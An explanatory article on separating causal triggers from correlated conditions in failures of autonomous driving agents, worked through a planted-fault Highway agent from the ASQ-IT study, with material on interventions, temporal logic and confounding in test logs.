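# Telling causal triggers from correlated conditions when autonomous agents fail

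## What separates a trigger from a correlated condition

Failure analysis for autonomous agents tries to find out why a program that chooses its own actions, such as one driving a simulated car, did something it should not have done. Many conditions are present when a run fails, such as the car's lane, the positions of nearby cars, and the density of traffic. If one of these conditions, or several together, caused the failure, that is the trigger. The rest were only present at the time, but some occur in failing runs so regularly that they look like triggers too.

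Amitai, Amir and Avni (2025), in *ASQ-IT*, built an agent with a planted failure, so they knew what triggered it. ASQ-IT is a system that searches recorded driving for clips matching a user's query, and its second user study asked participants to debug this agent. The agent controls one car in Highway, a simulator of a four-lane road drawn with lane 1 at the top of the screen and lane 4 at the bottom. At first, a program named policy A drives the car normally. Once the car is in lane 2 and above another car on the screen, policy B takes over and steers at other cars.

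Participants watched two clips of a fault, which the researchers told them was "trying to collide with other cars", and had to work out what triggered it. One participant, A3, noticed that in both clips the green car was above a blue one and in lane 2, though the lane might not have mattered. A3 started with two hypotheses, "lane 2 and above" and plain "above", and later added lane 2 by itself, and both clips fit all three.

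### The terms, applied to the planted agent

An *agent* is a system that chooses its own actions from what it observes, and a *policy* is the rule that turns observations into actions. Here the agent is the whole program driving the green car, including policies A and B and the switch between them. Both policies are neural networks that Amitai and colleagues trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error to earn a numerical reward.

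A *condition* is a true-or-false statement about a moment or stretch of a run. The simulator supplies positions and speeds, and a few lines of code turn them into conditions. For example, "in lane 2" is true when the green car's vertical coordinate falls within a certain range, and the code checks "behind another car" by comparing the green car's horizontal position with those of other cars in the same lane. "In lane 2 and above another car" is a *conjunctive condition*, which is true only when all its parts are true at the same time.

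The *fault* is the unwanted behaviour that needs explaining, here steering towards other cars. The *failure* is the violated requirement that ends or spoils the run, here a collision. Either can occur without the other. If a blue car pulls away before the green one reaches it, there is a fault but no failure. Policy A may also misjudge a gap and crash when policy B is not involved, which is a failure unrelated to the planted fault.

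The *defect* is the flaw inside the agent that lets a trigger produce a fault. In this agent, it is the switch that hands control to policy B. Amitai and colleagues planted it to imitate an agent that meets situations outside its training. In an agent that went wrong without a planted defect, the flaw would more likely lie in a network's learned weights, where nobody could identify it by inspection alone. Without the defect, being in lane 2 above another car is ordinary driving, so whether a condition is a trigger depends on the agent.

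A *trigger* is a condition that brings about the fault, so preventing it in time would have prevented the fault unless another trigger was also present. A *correlated condition* occurs more often in failing runs but does not help to produce the fault. For example, in heavy traffic the green car spends more time behind other cars. It is also more likely to be above another car when it is in lane 2, and policy B has more cars to hit. The recordings will therefore show a correlation between crashes and being behind another car, even if being behind a car does not contribute to crashes. Traffic density is a *confounder* here because it influences both the condition and the failure, which makes them occur together.

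### Seeing a condition and setting it

The remedy is an *intervention*, which means setting the condition from outside instead of waiting for it to occur. *Grasping Causality for the Explanation of Criticality for Automated Driving* (Koopmann, Neurohr and colleagues, 2022) follows the computer scientist Judea Pearl in formally describing an intervention as deleting whatever normally determines the variable, putting the chosen value in its place and leaving the rest of the model alone. In Highway, an experimenter would place the green car behind a blue one whether or not the traffic would have brought it there.

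Two probabilities express the difference. P(failure | condition) is the share of runs that fail among those where the condition occurs on its own. P(failure | do(condition)) is the share of all runs that would fail if someone made the condition hold, regardless of what normally determines it.

Some invented numbers show how far apart they can be. Suppose that traffic is dense in half of all runs and light in the other half, and that all crashes come from the planted trigger. Dense runs crash 60% of the time and light runs 10%, and within each kind of traffic it makes no difference whether the green car was behind another. It is behind another car in 80% of dense runs and 20% of light ones. Someone reading the recordings finds that four fifths of the "behind" runs had dense traffic, so their crash rate is

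0.6 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.50,

while the runs in which the car was not behind another crash at a rate of 0.20. Being behind a car appears to more than double the danger. An experimenter who sets the condition leaves the traffic as it was, half dense and half light, and gets

0.6 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.35

with the car behind another and exactly the same without. The whole apparent effect came from the weights. In general, with *c* standing for the states of the confounder,

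P(failure | do(condition)) = Σ P(failure | condition, *c*) · P(*c*),

whereas plain observation uses P(*c* | condition) in the last place. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CADET*, apply the same sum to programs that plan a car's path. Their confounder is the scene context, which covers weather, road geometry, traffic density and biases in how people collected the data.

Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety*, measured the difference between a trigger and a correlated condition in a T-shaped maze. A reward pill lay at the end of the left or right arm, and the floor was either grass or sand. They trained one agent only in mazes where the floor type indicated the pill's side, and another in all four combinations of floor and pill position. When floor and pill went together, both agents went left for a left-hand pill with probability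 0.996, so watching them succeed could not reveal which cue each one followed. The experimenters then set the pill's position independently of the floor. The second agent still went left for a left-hand pill with probability 0.996, but the first did so with probability 0.536, close to chance. When they set the floor instead, the first agent's choice followed it with a probability of about 0.99.

There are two mistakes here that are easy to confuse. The first maze agent learned from a correlate, going by the floor when its trainers wanted it to go for the pill. An analyst who watches it collect pills and concludes that pills guide it makes a separate mistake, because the floor causes the agent's turn, even if it is a poor reason for turning. Similarly, Guo and colleagues give the example of a driving planner that slows near a certain building façade because human drivers often slowed there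 in its training data. The façade poses no danger, but it would be a genuine trigger of that planner's braking. Asking whether an object could plausibly matter to a driver is therefore useful for judging the agent's quality, but risky to rely on when looking for what triggered its behavior.

A condition can also raise the failure rate when an experimenter sets it and still not be the trigger. If an experimenter makes the traffic in Highway denser, crashes go up, and density does cause the increase. It does so by creating more occasions on which the green car is in lane 2 above another, and by putting more cars in policy B's way afterwards. If the experimenter keeps the green car out of lane 2, policy B never starts, however dense the traffic, and the only crashes left are those policy A causes by itself. An upstream influence like density is harder to dismiss than "behind another car" because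 it passes the first experimental test anyone is likely to run.

### The cause of one crash and a rule about the agent

"Being in lane 2 above another car makes this agent attack" is a general claim about how the agent will behave. "This run ended in a crash because the car moved into lane 2 above a blue car a moment earlier" is a claim about one event. Kacianka and Pretschner (2021), in *Designing Accountable Systems*, call the first "type causality", which looks forward, and the second "actual causality", which looks back. In their example, texting at the wheel causes accidents with some probability, but whether Alice's texting caused her crash is a separate question.

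For the planted agent, either claim can be true without the other. The general rule is true by construction, but policy A may cause a given crash on its own, and in another run the trigger may occur without a crash. P(failure | do(condition)) describes an average over thousands of runs, so it is not enough by itself to determine what happened in one of them.

For a single run, the natural tool is the *counterfactual run*, which repeats the run with one thing changed and, as far as possible, everything else kept the same. Déletang and colleagues describe how to do this in a simulator. The experimenter rewinds a recorded run to a chosen step, changes the state there, and continues from that point with the same random numbers. In Highway, that could mean moving the green car to lane 3 just before policy B would have taken over. If the new run ends without a crash, the condition has passed the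 *but-for test*, meaning that but for the condition, the failure would not have happened.

The test can miss real causes. In an example from Kacianka and Pretschner, Alice is texting while Bob runs a red light, and Bob would have caused the accident anyway. The crash still happens without the texting, so Alice is not a cause under the test, although most people would count her as one. Similarly, if the planted agent is moved out of lane 2 at one moment, it may drift back above a different car a few seconds later and still crash. This is why the definition of a trigger makes an exception for a second trigger. Even for one run, how to reproduce a failure and how to avoid it are separate questions, and *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems* (Yaacov, Elimelech and colleagues, 2026) points out that answering one does not answer the other.

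### "Triggering condition" in ISO 21448

ISO 21448, the road-vehicle standard on the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), has a term close to "trigger". The standard covers danger from systems that work as built but whose specification or abilities fall short. ISO (2022) defines a triggering condition, in entry 3.30, as a "specific condition of a scenario" that acts as "an initiator for a subsequent system reaction", where the reaction contributes to hazardous behaviour or to an inability to deal with certain foreseeable misuse by people. In ISO's vocabulary, the planted agent's fault is a hazardous behaviour and its defect is a "functional insufficiency". The word "fault" belongs to ISO 26262, a companion standard that deals with malfunctions.

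Part of this definition is plainly causal, because a condition that initiates a reaction does more than accompany it, and a note to the entry adds that the triggering condition "activates" the functional insufficiency. *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024) gives a simple example. A cruise-control system uses a radar whose field of view is too narrow for bends, and the triggering condition is a slower vehicle ahead in the same lane on a curved road. The system brakes too late, and the car hits the slower vehicle. The narrow radar is the defect, and the trigger has two parts, much like lane 2 and above. The collision requires both, since an empty bend has no vehicle to hit and the radar works properly on a straight road. ISO allows for such combinations. Under one note, a trigger can consist of several conditions that build up gradually,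 and under another, an act of misuse may be only part of a triggering condition.

However, the definition is weaker than a but-for test, because "contributing to" leaves open whether the hazardous behaviour would have occurred anyway. The entry gives no test for this. Putze, Westhofen and colleagues (2023) point out in *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* that the definition also relies on "hazardous behaviour", which neither standard defines, and that defining it by its causes would make the terms circular. They propose to call any behaviour hazardous if it can lead to a hazard, and to define "hazard" by harm alone. The missing definition hardly matters for a car that steers at other cars, but it would for an agent that merely keeps a slightly short distance.

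ISO calls a condition whose ability to initiate the reaction is "not yet established" a *potential* triggering condition. In practice, people often drop the word "potential". In *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving*, Adee, Gansch and colleagues (2023) searched for conditions under which a lidar system, which senses its surroundings with laser light, misses objects. Two experts proposed an initial set of conditions. Statistical tests on about twenty thousand recorded instances then picked out scenes that fitted this set badly, and the experts looked through those scenes for further candidates, such as traffic density. The method partly accounts for density as a possible confounder by checking whether it is related both to missed objects and to how far objects hide one another. But it doesn't include changing a scene to see how the lidar responds,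 so by ISO's definition it produces a list of potential triggering conditions. "Above another car" would also be a potential triggering condition after A3's two clips.

### What a wrong answer costs

Suppose A3 had identified "above another car" as the trigger, and a developer had then forbidden the agent to be above another car. The attacks would stop, since the planted trigger could no longer occur. But the agent could no longer use lanes 1 and 3 whenever a car was below it, though policy A drives there without trouble. If A3 had identified "lane 2" instead, banning the agent from that lane would be no better, because it couldn't cross from lane 1 to lane 3. Either repair would pass a check that only counted crashes. Koopmann and colleagues raise the same objection to blanket safety rules such as "always keep five metres from other road users". They argue that a rule not based on a causal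 finding may make a car drive inefficiently where there was no danger, for instance by giving parked cars needless room, and that nobody can be sure the rule carries over to related dangers.

A repair aimed at dense traffic would reduce crashes without removing the switch to policy B. With the invented figures from before, keeping the agent off busy roads would cut its crash rate from 35% to 10%, which a developer could easily mistake for success. But one blue car below the agent in lane 2 would still trigger the switch, even on an otherwise empty road.

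## Writing down the failure and the candidate conditions

A recording contains only numbers, so a program has to work out when "above" and "lane 2" were each true before anyone can test one against the other. Highway belongs to HighwayEnv, an open-source simulator. The Farama Foundation's *Observations*, a page of the simulator's documentation, describes each moment as a table with one row per car. The columns give the car's position along the road (x) and across it (y), and its speed in both directions. In the page's example, the agent's car is at x = 5, y = 4, a second car is at x = −10, y = 4, and a third is at x = 13, y = 8. Since y increases down the screen, the third car is in a lower lane than the other two.

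### From coordinates to conditions

Amitai and colleagues give each lane a range of y values. If lane 2 covers 2 to 6 and lane 3 covers 6 to 10, the agent's car and the second car are in lane 2 and the third is in lane 3. "Behind" is true when some other car in the agent's lane has a larger x:

behind: there is a car *j* with lane(*j*) = lane(agent) and x(*j*) > x(agent).

It is false in the example. The second car is in the agent's lane but 15 metres back, and the third is further along the road but one lane down.

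For "above", Amitai and colleagues say only that the calculation is similar. A reasonable version looks for a car in a lower lane that is roughly level with the agent:

above: there is a car *j* with lane(*j*) > lane(agent) and |x(*j*) − x(agent)| < *d*.

The choice of *d* can determine whether a frame contains the planted trigger. *Dynasto* (Humeniuk, Hamdaqa and colleagues, 2026), which tests driving programs in the same simulator, treats two cars as side by side when their x values differ by less than a car's length. In the example, the third car is 8 metres further along than the agent, so the agent is not above it with *d* = 5 metres but is with *d* = 10 metres. Because the agent is also in lane 2, the frame contains the planted trigger under the larger value.

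Even "same lane" has two sensible definitions. Humeniuk and colleagues count two cars as sharing a lane if their y values differ by less than a small threshold. Another rule assigns each lane a range of y values. Cars at y = 5.9 and y = 6.1 share a lane under the first rule, but not under the second if a lane boundary falls between them.

Ordinary coding mistakes can also make a condition wrong. HighwayEnv can list the other cars' positions relative to the agent while leaving the agent's own row absolute, and code that compares the two rows directly will misjudge which cars are behind the agent. The Farama Foundation's *Neighbour vehicles* describes a related error in the simulator itself. Before version 1.12, the search for neighbouring cars covered only the current lane segment, so it could miss a car directly ahead on maps with junctions or merging lanes.

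People also mix up these relations. In the first ASQ-IT user study, laypeople matched queries to clips and to descriptions in words. Some confused "behind" with "in front of", unsure whether the agent was behind another car or had one behind it. This confusion, together with trouble with constraints on the middle of a clip, accounted for about 90% of the wrong answers. Writing "the green car is behind a blue car" instead of just "behind" removes the ambiguity.

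### Adding order

A condition describes one frame, but a trigger comes before its effect, so a hypothesis must also express their order. ASQ-IT uses linear temporal logic over finite traces, a formal language for statements about sequences that end. Users never see the formulas, and instead use drop-down menus to choose a start, an end and a constraint on what happens in between. The menus allow 30,000 different queries in Highway.

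*Formal Explanations for Linear Temporal Logic over Finite Traces* (Fionda, Ielo and Ricca, 2026) gives the standard definitions. "Eventually p" is true of a clip if p holds in at least one frame, and "always p" is true if p holds in every frame. "p until q" is true if q holds in some frame and p holds in every earlier frame. In the table, clips 1 and 2 come from Amitai and colleagues, and clip 3 is an addition that distinguishes "always" from "until".

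| Clip | Frame 1 | Frame 2 | Frame 3 | Eventually behind | Always lane 1 | Lane 1 until behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | lane 1 | lane 1 | lane 2 | false | false | false |
| 2 | lane 1 | lane 1 | lane 1, behind | true | true | true |
| 3 | lane 1 | lane 1 | lane 2, behind | true | false | true |

Clip 1 fails "lane 1 until behind" because the agent never gets behind another car. Clip 3 passes because the agent stays in lane 1 for every frame before it gets behind another car.

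Amitai and colleagues print the verdicts on "always lane 1" the wrong way round. Their definition of "until" also requires p to hold in the frame where q becomes true. Under that definition, clip 3 would fail, and "lane 1 until lane 2" could never be true, because a car cannot be in both lanes at once.

When a condition joins two parts with "and", it matters where "eventually" goes. Suppose the green car is above another car while in lane 1, then moves to lane 2, where no car is below it. "Eventually lane 2" and "eventually above" are both true of that clip, but "eventually (lane 2 and above)" is false. Only the last formula describes the planted trigger.

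Where a recording stops can also change the verdict. Fionda and colleagues give the example of a delivery agent that must charge in the next frame after its battery runs low. If the battery is low in the last frame, the agent has broken the rule, because there is no next frame. Similarly, a clip that ends just as the planted agent enters lane 2 above a blue car would count against the claim that an attack comes next.

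A recording can miss a condition that lasts less time than the gap between frames. By default, HighwayEnv computes 15 steps a second but the agent makes one decision a second, according to the Farama Foundation. With *d* = 5, a car that overtakes another at a relative speed of 12 metres a second is level with it for about 0.8 seconds, so a recording with one frame per decision could miss this.

### What counts as the same failure

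An experimenter who changes something and reruns a simulation needs a rule for deciding whether the original failure has come back. Elimelech, Yaacov and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality*, developed such a rule for a simulated car that a neural network steers along a track with round obstacles. They search for the smallest group of obstacles that reproduces a given crash. In one example, they removed the second obstacle and the car still crashed, but at a different place. A pass/fail flag would record the same result for both runs, which would suggest that the second obstacle had nothing to do with the original crash.

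Comparing full trajectories has the opposite problem, because almost any change to what the car senses will shift its path slightly. No changed run would count as a repeat, so no group of obstacles could explain the crash. Elimelech and colleagues therefore leave the user to group similar runs, and in their own experiments group crashes by the obstacle struck. Yaacov, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Analysis of Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Continuous Inputs*, record the outcome as 1 if the car finishes the track and −*i* if it crashes on or near obstacle *i*.

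Defining the failure by the object struck works less well for the planted agent, because policy B steers at whatever cars are around. If an experimenter removes the blue car it hit, it may hit another one, which would count as a new failure even though the fault is the same. A better failure type for finding the general rule behind the attacks is "the green car turned towards another car and hit it". This leaves out most crashes in which policy A merely misjudged a gap. Recording the start of the turn separately also helps, since the blue car may get away.

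Humeniuk and colleagues group failures by the events leading up to them. They turn each run into a list of events, such as another car cutting in, then braking, then the collision. The distance between two runs is the number of insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one list into the other. The method reduced roughly 200 failures per driving program to about 12 patterns, after they had tuned it on about 100 hand-labelled scenarios. These patterns are useful for choosing which crashes to investigate, but they make a poor definition of "the same failure" in a causal test. If the definition includes the cut-in, no run without one can count as the same failure, so the cut-in will always look necessary.

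An analyst also has to decide which collisions to leave out. Humeniuk and colleagues discard those in which the other car broke a safety rule first, for instance by cutting in too close for the tested car to react.

### What to vary and what to hold fixed

Elimelech and colleagues divide a scene into parameters and elements. Parameters, such as the track's curve and width, affect the whole run and have no "absent" setting, since every track has a width. Elements, such as obstacles, are separate things that an experimenter can remove one at a time. Elimelech and colleagues hold the parameters fixed and vary only the elements, so their explanations implicitly apply only to that track. They argue that fixing the parameters would be right even if parameters had an "absent" setting, because changing the track could change the type of failure.

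In Highway, the shape of the road and the number of lanes are parameters, and the blue cars are elements. "Lane 2" describes the agent's position, which depends on its earlier actions, so it is neither a parameter nor an element. A search that only removes blue cars could find the car the agent was above, but it would never return "lane 2". An analyst has to list that condition separately and have a way to set it.

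An element the agent never observed also cannot be part of the explanation. In the setting Elimelech and colleagues use, an obstacle can change the car's path only by changing what the car's sensor detects, so obstacles beyond the crash site played no part. They still keep the unobserved obstacles in the model because the car may drive on and meet them once an experimenter removes the obstacle it originally hit.

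In Highway, the rule would considerably shorten the list of candidate conditions. There are 50 other vehicles on the road by default, but the agent's table has only five rows, including one for itself, and omits vehicles behind it. However, the other cars react to one another, unlike obstacles on a track. A car outside the table could brake and force a listed car to brake, or hit the agent's car from behind. For moving traffic, the rule therefore excludes only an unlisted car's direct influence on the agent's decisions.

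### Triggers that the conditions cannot express

A badly chosen threshold can make the right explanation look wrong. Suppose the planted switch treats the agent as above any car in a lower lane within 10 metres along the road, while the analyst's code uses 5. If the agent attacks after coming within only 8 metres of such a car, the analyst's code will record "in lane 2, not above", which looks like proof that being in lane 2 is enough to trigger the attack. If the analyst has kept the raw coordinates, recomputing "above" with several values of *d* will reveal that the threshold was too small.

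Conditions that record only whether an object is present lose information in a similar way. In one crash that Yaacov and colleagues analysed, removing any one of five obstacles prevented the collision, so all five looked equally important, although only three were needed to reproduce it. When the researchers moved the obstacles by varying distances instead of removing them, those three ranked above the other two.

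A missing variable is harder to notice. The raw data in Highway include speed, but ASQ-IT's conditions cover only lanes and relative positions. Participants in the first study asked for speed and distance as well. In the second study, participant A7 initially suspected that the agent misbehaved when it fell behind faster cars and tried to catch up, but could not express this in a query. A7 eventually found the planted trigger, after nine queries and 72 videos, but only because the trigger did not involve speed.

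For another agent, speed might be essential. Humeniuk and colleagues calculate the safe gap between two cars in a lane from both cars' speeds. With their values for braking, reaction time and minimum distance, the formula becomes

safe gap = (v_f² − v_l²)/10 + 0.2 v_f + 5,

where v_f is the speed of the following car and v_l that of the leading car, in metres per second. If both drive at 25, the safe gap is 10 metres. If the leading car drives at 20, it is 32.5 metres. A gap of 20 metres is therefore ample in one case and much too short in the other.

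Suppose an agent loses control whenever the gap is too short for the speeds involved. An analyst with only lanes and positions would record "behind, 20 metres" in both cases, even though the agent failed in only one. No combination of the available conditions could separate the two cases, so the failure would look like chance. A missing variable is one possible reason why a condition causes a fault only some of the time.

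### The rival explanations

It is best to write down the rival explanations, and the result that would refute each, before testing any of them, because an explanation is otherwise easy to adjust to fit whatever the next clip contains. The first four explanations below fitted A3's two clips equally well, and more clips of the same kind would not have helped tell them apart.

In the table, an attack means that the green car starts steering at another car. Each rival is a proposal for the agent's only trigger. "Dense traffic" needs a numerical threshold, such as at least eight other cars within 50 metres. "No external trigger" means that attacks start by chance or after a set time, wherever the cars are.

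| Rival explanation | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|
| Lane 2 and above | The agent drives normally in lane 2 above another car, or starts an attack before the two conditions have occurred together |
| Above alone | The agent drives normally above another car in lane 1 or lane 3 |
| Lane 2 alone | The agent drives normally in lane 2 with no car below it |
| Either one | The agent drives normally with just one of the two conditions present |
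| Dense traffic | The agent attacks with only one other car on the road, or drives normally in dense traffic when an experimenter keeps it out of lane 2 |
| No external trigger | Changing the agent's lane or the other cars' positions, and nothing else, changes whether an attack starts |

The timing in the first row needs care. Once policy B is in control, the green car may chase others into any lane, so an attack under way in lane 3 does not count against "lane 2 and above". What would count is an attack that starts in a run where the two conditions have never been true together, up to and including the frame in which it starts. In temporal logic, with ¬ for "not" and ∧ for "and", the query for such a run is

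¬(lane 2 ∧ above) until (attack starts ∧ ¬(lane 2 ∧ above)).

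## What recorded runs can and cannot show

Recordings are usually the first evidence an analyst has, and they can already count against some of the rival explanations. The table summarizes an invented log of 1,000 runs by the planted agent, each lasting a few seconds. A program sorted the runs by what was true in the first frame, and the table gives the number in each group that ended in a collision.

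| | Above another car | Not above another car |
|---|---|---|
| In lane 2 | 180 of 200 | 2 of 100 |
| In another lane | 1 of 50 | 13 of 650 |

Policy B drives in the runs that start with the trigger. It hits another car in 90% of them, and in the rest its target gets away. Policy A drives in all other runs and crashes in 2% of them because it misjudges a gap.

Suppose the analyst had recorded "above" but not the lane. Of the 250 runs in which the agent was above another car, 181 (72.4%) ended in a collision, compared with only 15 (2%) of the other 750. "Above" looks like a trigger because 200 of those 250 runs were also in lane 2. In the remaining 50, collisions were no more common than in runs where the agent was not above another car. "Lane 2" looks like a trigger for the same reason, with collisions in 60.7% of lane 2 runs and 2% of the rest.

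Dense traffic also seems dangerous. There were 149 collisions in 410 dense runs and 47 in the 590 others. Splitting both groups by whether the trigger was present gives a different picture:

| | Lane 2 and above | All other runs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense traffic | 144 of 160 (90%) | 5 of 250 (2%) | 149 of 410 (36%) |
| Lighter traffic | 36 of 40 (90%) | 11 of 550 (2%) | 47 of 590 (8%) |

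Traffic density makes no difference to the crash rate among runs with the trigger, or among runs without it. Dense runs crashed more often (36% against 8%) because the trigger occurred in 39% of them and only 7% of the others.

### Scoring rules against the log

Some methods automatically search a log for conditions correlated with failure. Two common measures of a rule are its precision, the share of matching runs that failed, and its recall, the share of failed runs that match the rule. On the invented log, five of the rival explanations score as follows.

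| Rule | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Lane 2 and above | 90.0% | 91.8% |
| Above | 72.4% | 92.3% |
| Lane 2 | 60.7% | 92.9% |
| Either one | 52.3% | 93.4% |
| Dense traffic | 36.3% | 76.0% |

Selecting for the highest recall would pick "either one", while selecting for the highest precision would pick the right rule, but only if that rule is on the list. An analyst who had not thought of combining lane and position might stop at "above", because its scores are far better than real searches often achieve.

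Scores can be much lower, as Naziri and Stocco (2025) show in *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*. Their tool, Foresee, looks for near misses in crash-free simulated drives and reruns the few seconds around each one with a small change, such as a new steering angle for the nearest car. For each type of traffic scenario, they trained a random forest, a classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees, to identify which encounters turned into crashes. It used each encounter's shortest time to collision, distance and relative speed. Recall was between 0.64 and 0.86, apart from one scenario at 0.31. Precision was between 0.12 and 0.41, and at the lowest precision about seven of every eight warnings were false.

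Naziri and Stocco conclude that failures came from subtle combinations of the three features and rarely from one extreme value. In one scenario, their thresholds linked crashes to a time to collision above 1,482 seconds, a distance of more than 150 metres and a modest relative speed. Two cars 25 minutes from colliding would not crash within a ten-second clip unless something else changed. The features describe the original drive and omit the change that Foresee then made, which the crash may have depended on. Such a classifier can still help a tester decide where to look, but its rules are weak evidence about triggers.

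In their older lidar study, Adee and colleagues used a statistical model to pick scenes for experts to review. They called an outcome surprising if at most 5% of the outcomes in the training data were as improbable under the model. They sent a scene to the experts if more than 5% of its outcomes were surprising, which selected about 3.7% of the test scenes on average. The experts examined 62 scenes selected for missed objects and could suggest a new condition in 33 of them.

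Adding traffic density to the model reduced the number of selected scenes by 24.5% for missed objects and 49.5% for hidden ones. Adding a variable for whether vehicles were parked or moving increased the number of selected scenes for missed objects by 29%, so the experts rejected it. The reductions show that density helps predict misses. Density would also help predict crashes in the invented log if nobody had recorded lane and position. Adee and colleagues acknowledge that a variable missing from their model could explain density's apparent effect.

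### How the choice of runs distorts a log

A confounder can create a correlation, as traffic density did for "behind another car", but it can also hide a real cause. Suppose a car slows down in rain, and rain makes crashes more likely. Slow driving will then correlate with crashes, and high speed may look safe even if it is dangerous on any given road surface. Comparing fast and slow runs in the same weather would reveal the danger, if someone recorded the weather.

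Analysts who keep only the failures also lose the safe runs they need for comparison. In the invented log, 76% of the collisions happened in dense traffic, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds because 32% of the safe runs were in dense traffic too. All the collisions happened on a four-lane road, but so did all the safe runs. A3's two clips both showed the fault, so they included no safe run to compare against.

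In *Causality-driven Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Giamattei, Guerriero and colleagues (2024) give an example of twelve simulated tests, ten of which violated a requirement to keep a distance from other vehicles. Nine of those ten included a motorcycle or bicycle. They suggest that two-wheelers may trigger the fault, perhaps because the car's software detects them poorly, and that the tenth failure may have another cause. But the pattern is little more than a reasonable lead, because there are only two safe tests to compare and one of them also included a two-wheeler.

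Keeping only failed runs can even create correlations between unrelated conditions. Suppose high speed also makes policy A crash but is unrelated to the trigger. Collisions without the trigger must have another cause, so many of them will involve high speed. Among the collisions, high speed will then be correlated with being outside lane 2, although the two are unrelated across all runs.

Automated test generators distort logs in a similar way, because their purpose is to find failures. *Causality-aware Safety Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Tang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) tested Apollo, Baidu's driving system. Its guided search found 98.4 violations on average, compared with 7.5 for random testing in the same testing time. Foresee's results also changed with the choice of scenes. With one driving program, Naziri and Stocco got 0.09 collisions per moment when they picked moments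 simply because another vehicle was near, and 0.34 when they ranked moments by forecast risk. The driving program was the same within each comparison, so a failure rate from such a log depends on the search as much as on the agent.

Suppose a generator keeps every collision in the invented log but only one in ten safe runs. The collision rate rises from 2% to about 17% without the trigger, and from 90% to about 99% with it. The trigger multiplies the risk of collision by 45 in the full log, but appears to multiply it by only about 6 in the filtered one. The odds ratio, which compares collisions per safe run in the two groups, is 441 in both logs, because keeping one in ten safe runs multiplies both groups' odds by ten. The odds ratio is therefore more reliable for such a log, but only if the generator chose runs by their outcome alone.

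Many generators also build new tests from old failures. The search by Tang and colleagues adds each failing scenario to a pool and later alters the routes and speeds of its vehicles. Fifty crashes derived from one will share every condition the alterations left unchanged, so an analyst who counts them as independent will find many conditions that seem to occur every time. Similarly, Giamattei and colleagues found that their generator produced less varied tests when they set it to maximise violations than when they set it to cover different requirements.

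### When the agent chooses its own position

In these runs, policy A moved the green car into lane 2 in response to the traffic. The lane was not assigned, so being in lane 2 may be correlated with anything policy A reacts to. If policy A moved the car into lane 2 beside another car only when a fast car was closing in from behind, every run with the trigger would also contain a fast car behind, and recording more runs would not separate the two explanations. Traffic density is easier to separate from the trigger, because the trigger occurs in both dense and light traffic.

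A policy's behavior can also leave gaps in the log. If policy A always left lane 2 when there was no car below it, the log would not contain the 100 runs with "lane 2 only", and "lane 2" would fit the data as well as "lane 2 and above". The maze agents had this problem when grass and sand always indicated the pill's side. An experimenter can fill the gaps by setting up all four combinations of lane and position.

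After the switch to policy B, the fault changes the conditions. The green car soon comes close to another car, perhaps ends up behind it, and may enter its lane. If a program sorted runs by anything that happened before the collision, all of these would predict collisions. The invented log avoids this by using only the first frame. With longer runs, the analyst has to find the start of the attack and use only what came before it.

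The same problem appears in a collision that Tang and colleagues analysed. One other vehicle was at the right front of the tested car and another at the right rear. Their causal graph linked the collision to both vehicles' positions and to the tested car's acceleration. They explain that the car was accelerating to get out of danger when the vehicle behind it acted badly. If so, the danger came before the acceleration, which may not have helped cause the crash and may even have made it less likely.

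### Working from a causal graph

Some runs can't be repeated, such as those on public roads. Koopmann and colleagues explain that experiments are rarely possible there because researchers could only justify those they expected to make traffic safer or leave the risk unchanged, and could hardly get informed consent from everyone on the road. Researchers also couldn't cover a street in black ice to study poor grip. A test track or simulator avoids these problems, but its results apply to real traffic only if the causes work the same way there.

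The alternative is to combine recordings with explicit assumptions, usually written as a causal graph. The graph has a node for each variable and an arrow wherever one variable might directly influence another. Leaving out an arrow is a stronger assumption than including one, because it rules out a direct influence. For "behind another car", the graph would have arrows from traffic density to both "behind" and "collision", and an arrow from "behind" to "collision" for the influence in question.

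In that graph, "behind" and "collision" are also connected through density. Such a connection is called a back-door path because it starts with an arrow pointing into the condition. It produces a correlation even if the condition does nothing. If a set of recorded variables *z* blocks every back-door path, and the condition *x* influences none of them, the sum used earlier for this example gives the probability of the failure *y* under an intervention:

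P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | x, z) P(z).

For "above" in the invented log, *z* records whether the agent is in lane 2, which is true in 30% of runs. If being above another car does not influence the lane, and there is no other common cause, then the crash rate with "above" set to true is

0.90 × 0.30 + 0.02 × 0.70 = 0.284.

With "above" set to false, the crash rate is 2%. Adjustment lowers the rate for "above" from 72.4% to 28.4%, which is the correct rate if there were a car below the agent in every run. But 28.4% is an average of 90% in lane 2 and 2% elsewhere. An analyst who looked only at the average would conclude that "above" is moderately dangerous by itself, so it is better to compare the crash rates within each group before averaging them.

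The answer is accurate only if the graph is. If an important common cause is missing from the data, the formula gives a wrong number with no sign that it is wrong. Giamattei and colleagues use the example of a car's speed and its distance from the centre of the lane, which may both depend on the type of road. Without a record of the road type, or a good substitute for it, nobody can calculate the effect of speed from the recordings.

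Adjusting for too much is also a mistake. Suppose an analyst wants the effect of dense traffic and adjusts for "lane 2 and above". The trigger is present in 20% of all runs, so the calculation for dense traffic is

0.90 × 0.20 + 0.02 × 0.80 = 0.196,

and it is exactly the same for lighter traffic. Density now seems to have no effect at all. Yet if nothing else in the log influences both density and crashes, making traffic dense really does raise the crash rate from 8% to 36%, by bringing about the trigger more often. Adjusting for the trigger removes the very effect that the analyst wanted to measure. The earlier table of dense and lighter runs answers a narrower question, which is whether density does anything apart from producing the trigger.

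The formula also requires every combination of *x* and *z* to occur in the runs. If *z* distinguished all four lanes, there would be no crash rate for a car that is in lane 4 and above another car, because no lane lies below lane 4. Software may fill such a gap by extrapolating from the other lanes, but the result then depends on the shape of the fitted curve. Finally, the runs must be a fair sample of those the analyst wants to draw conclusions about. Logs from a generator that searches for failures don't meet this condition.

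### Learning the graph from data

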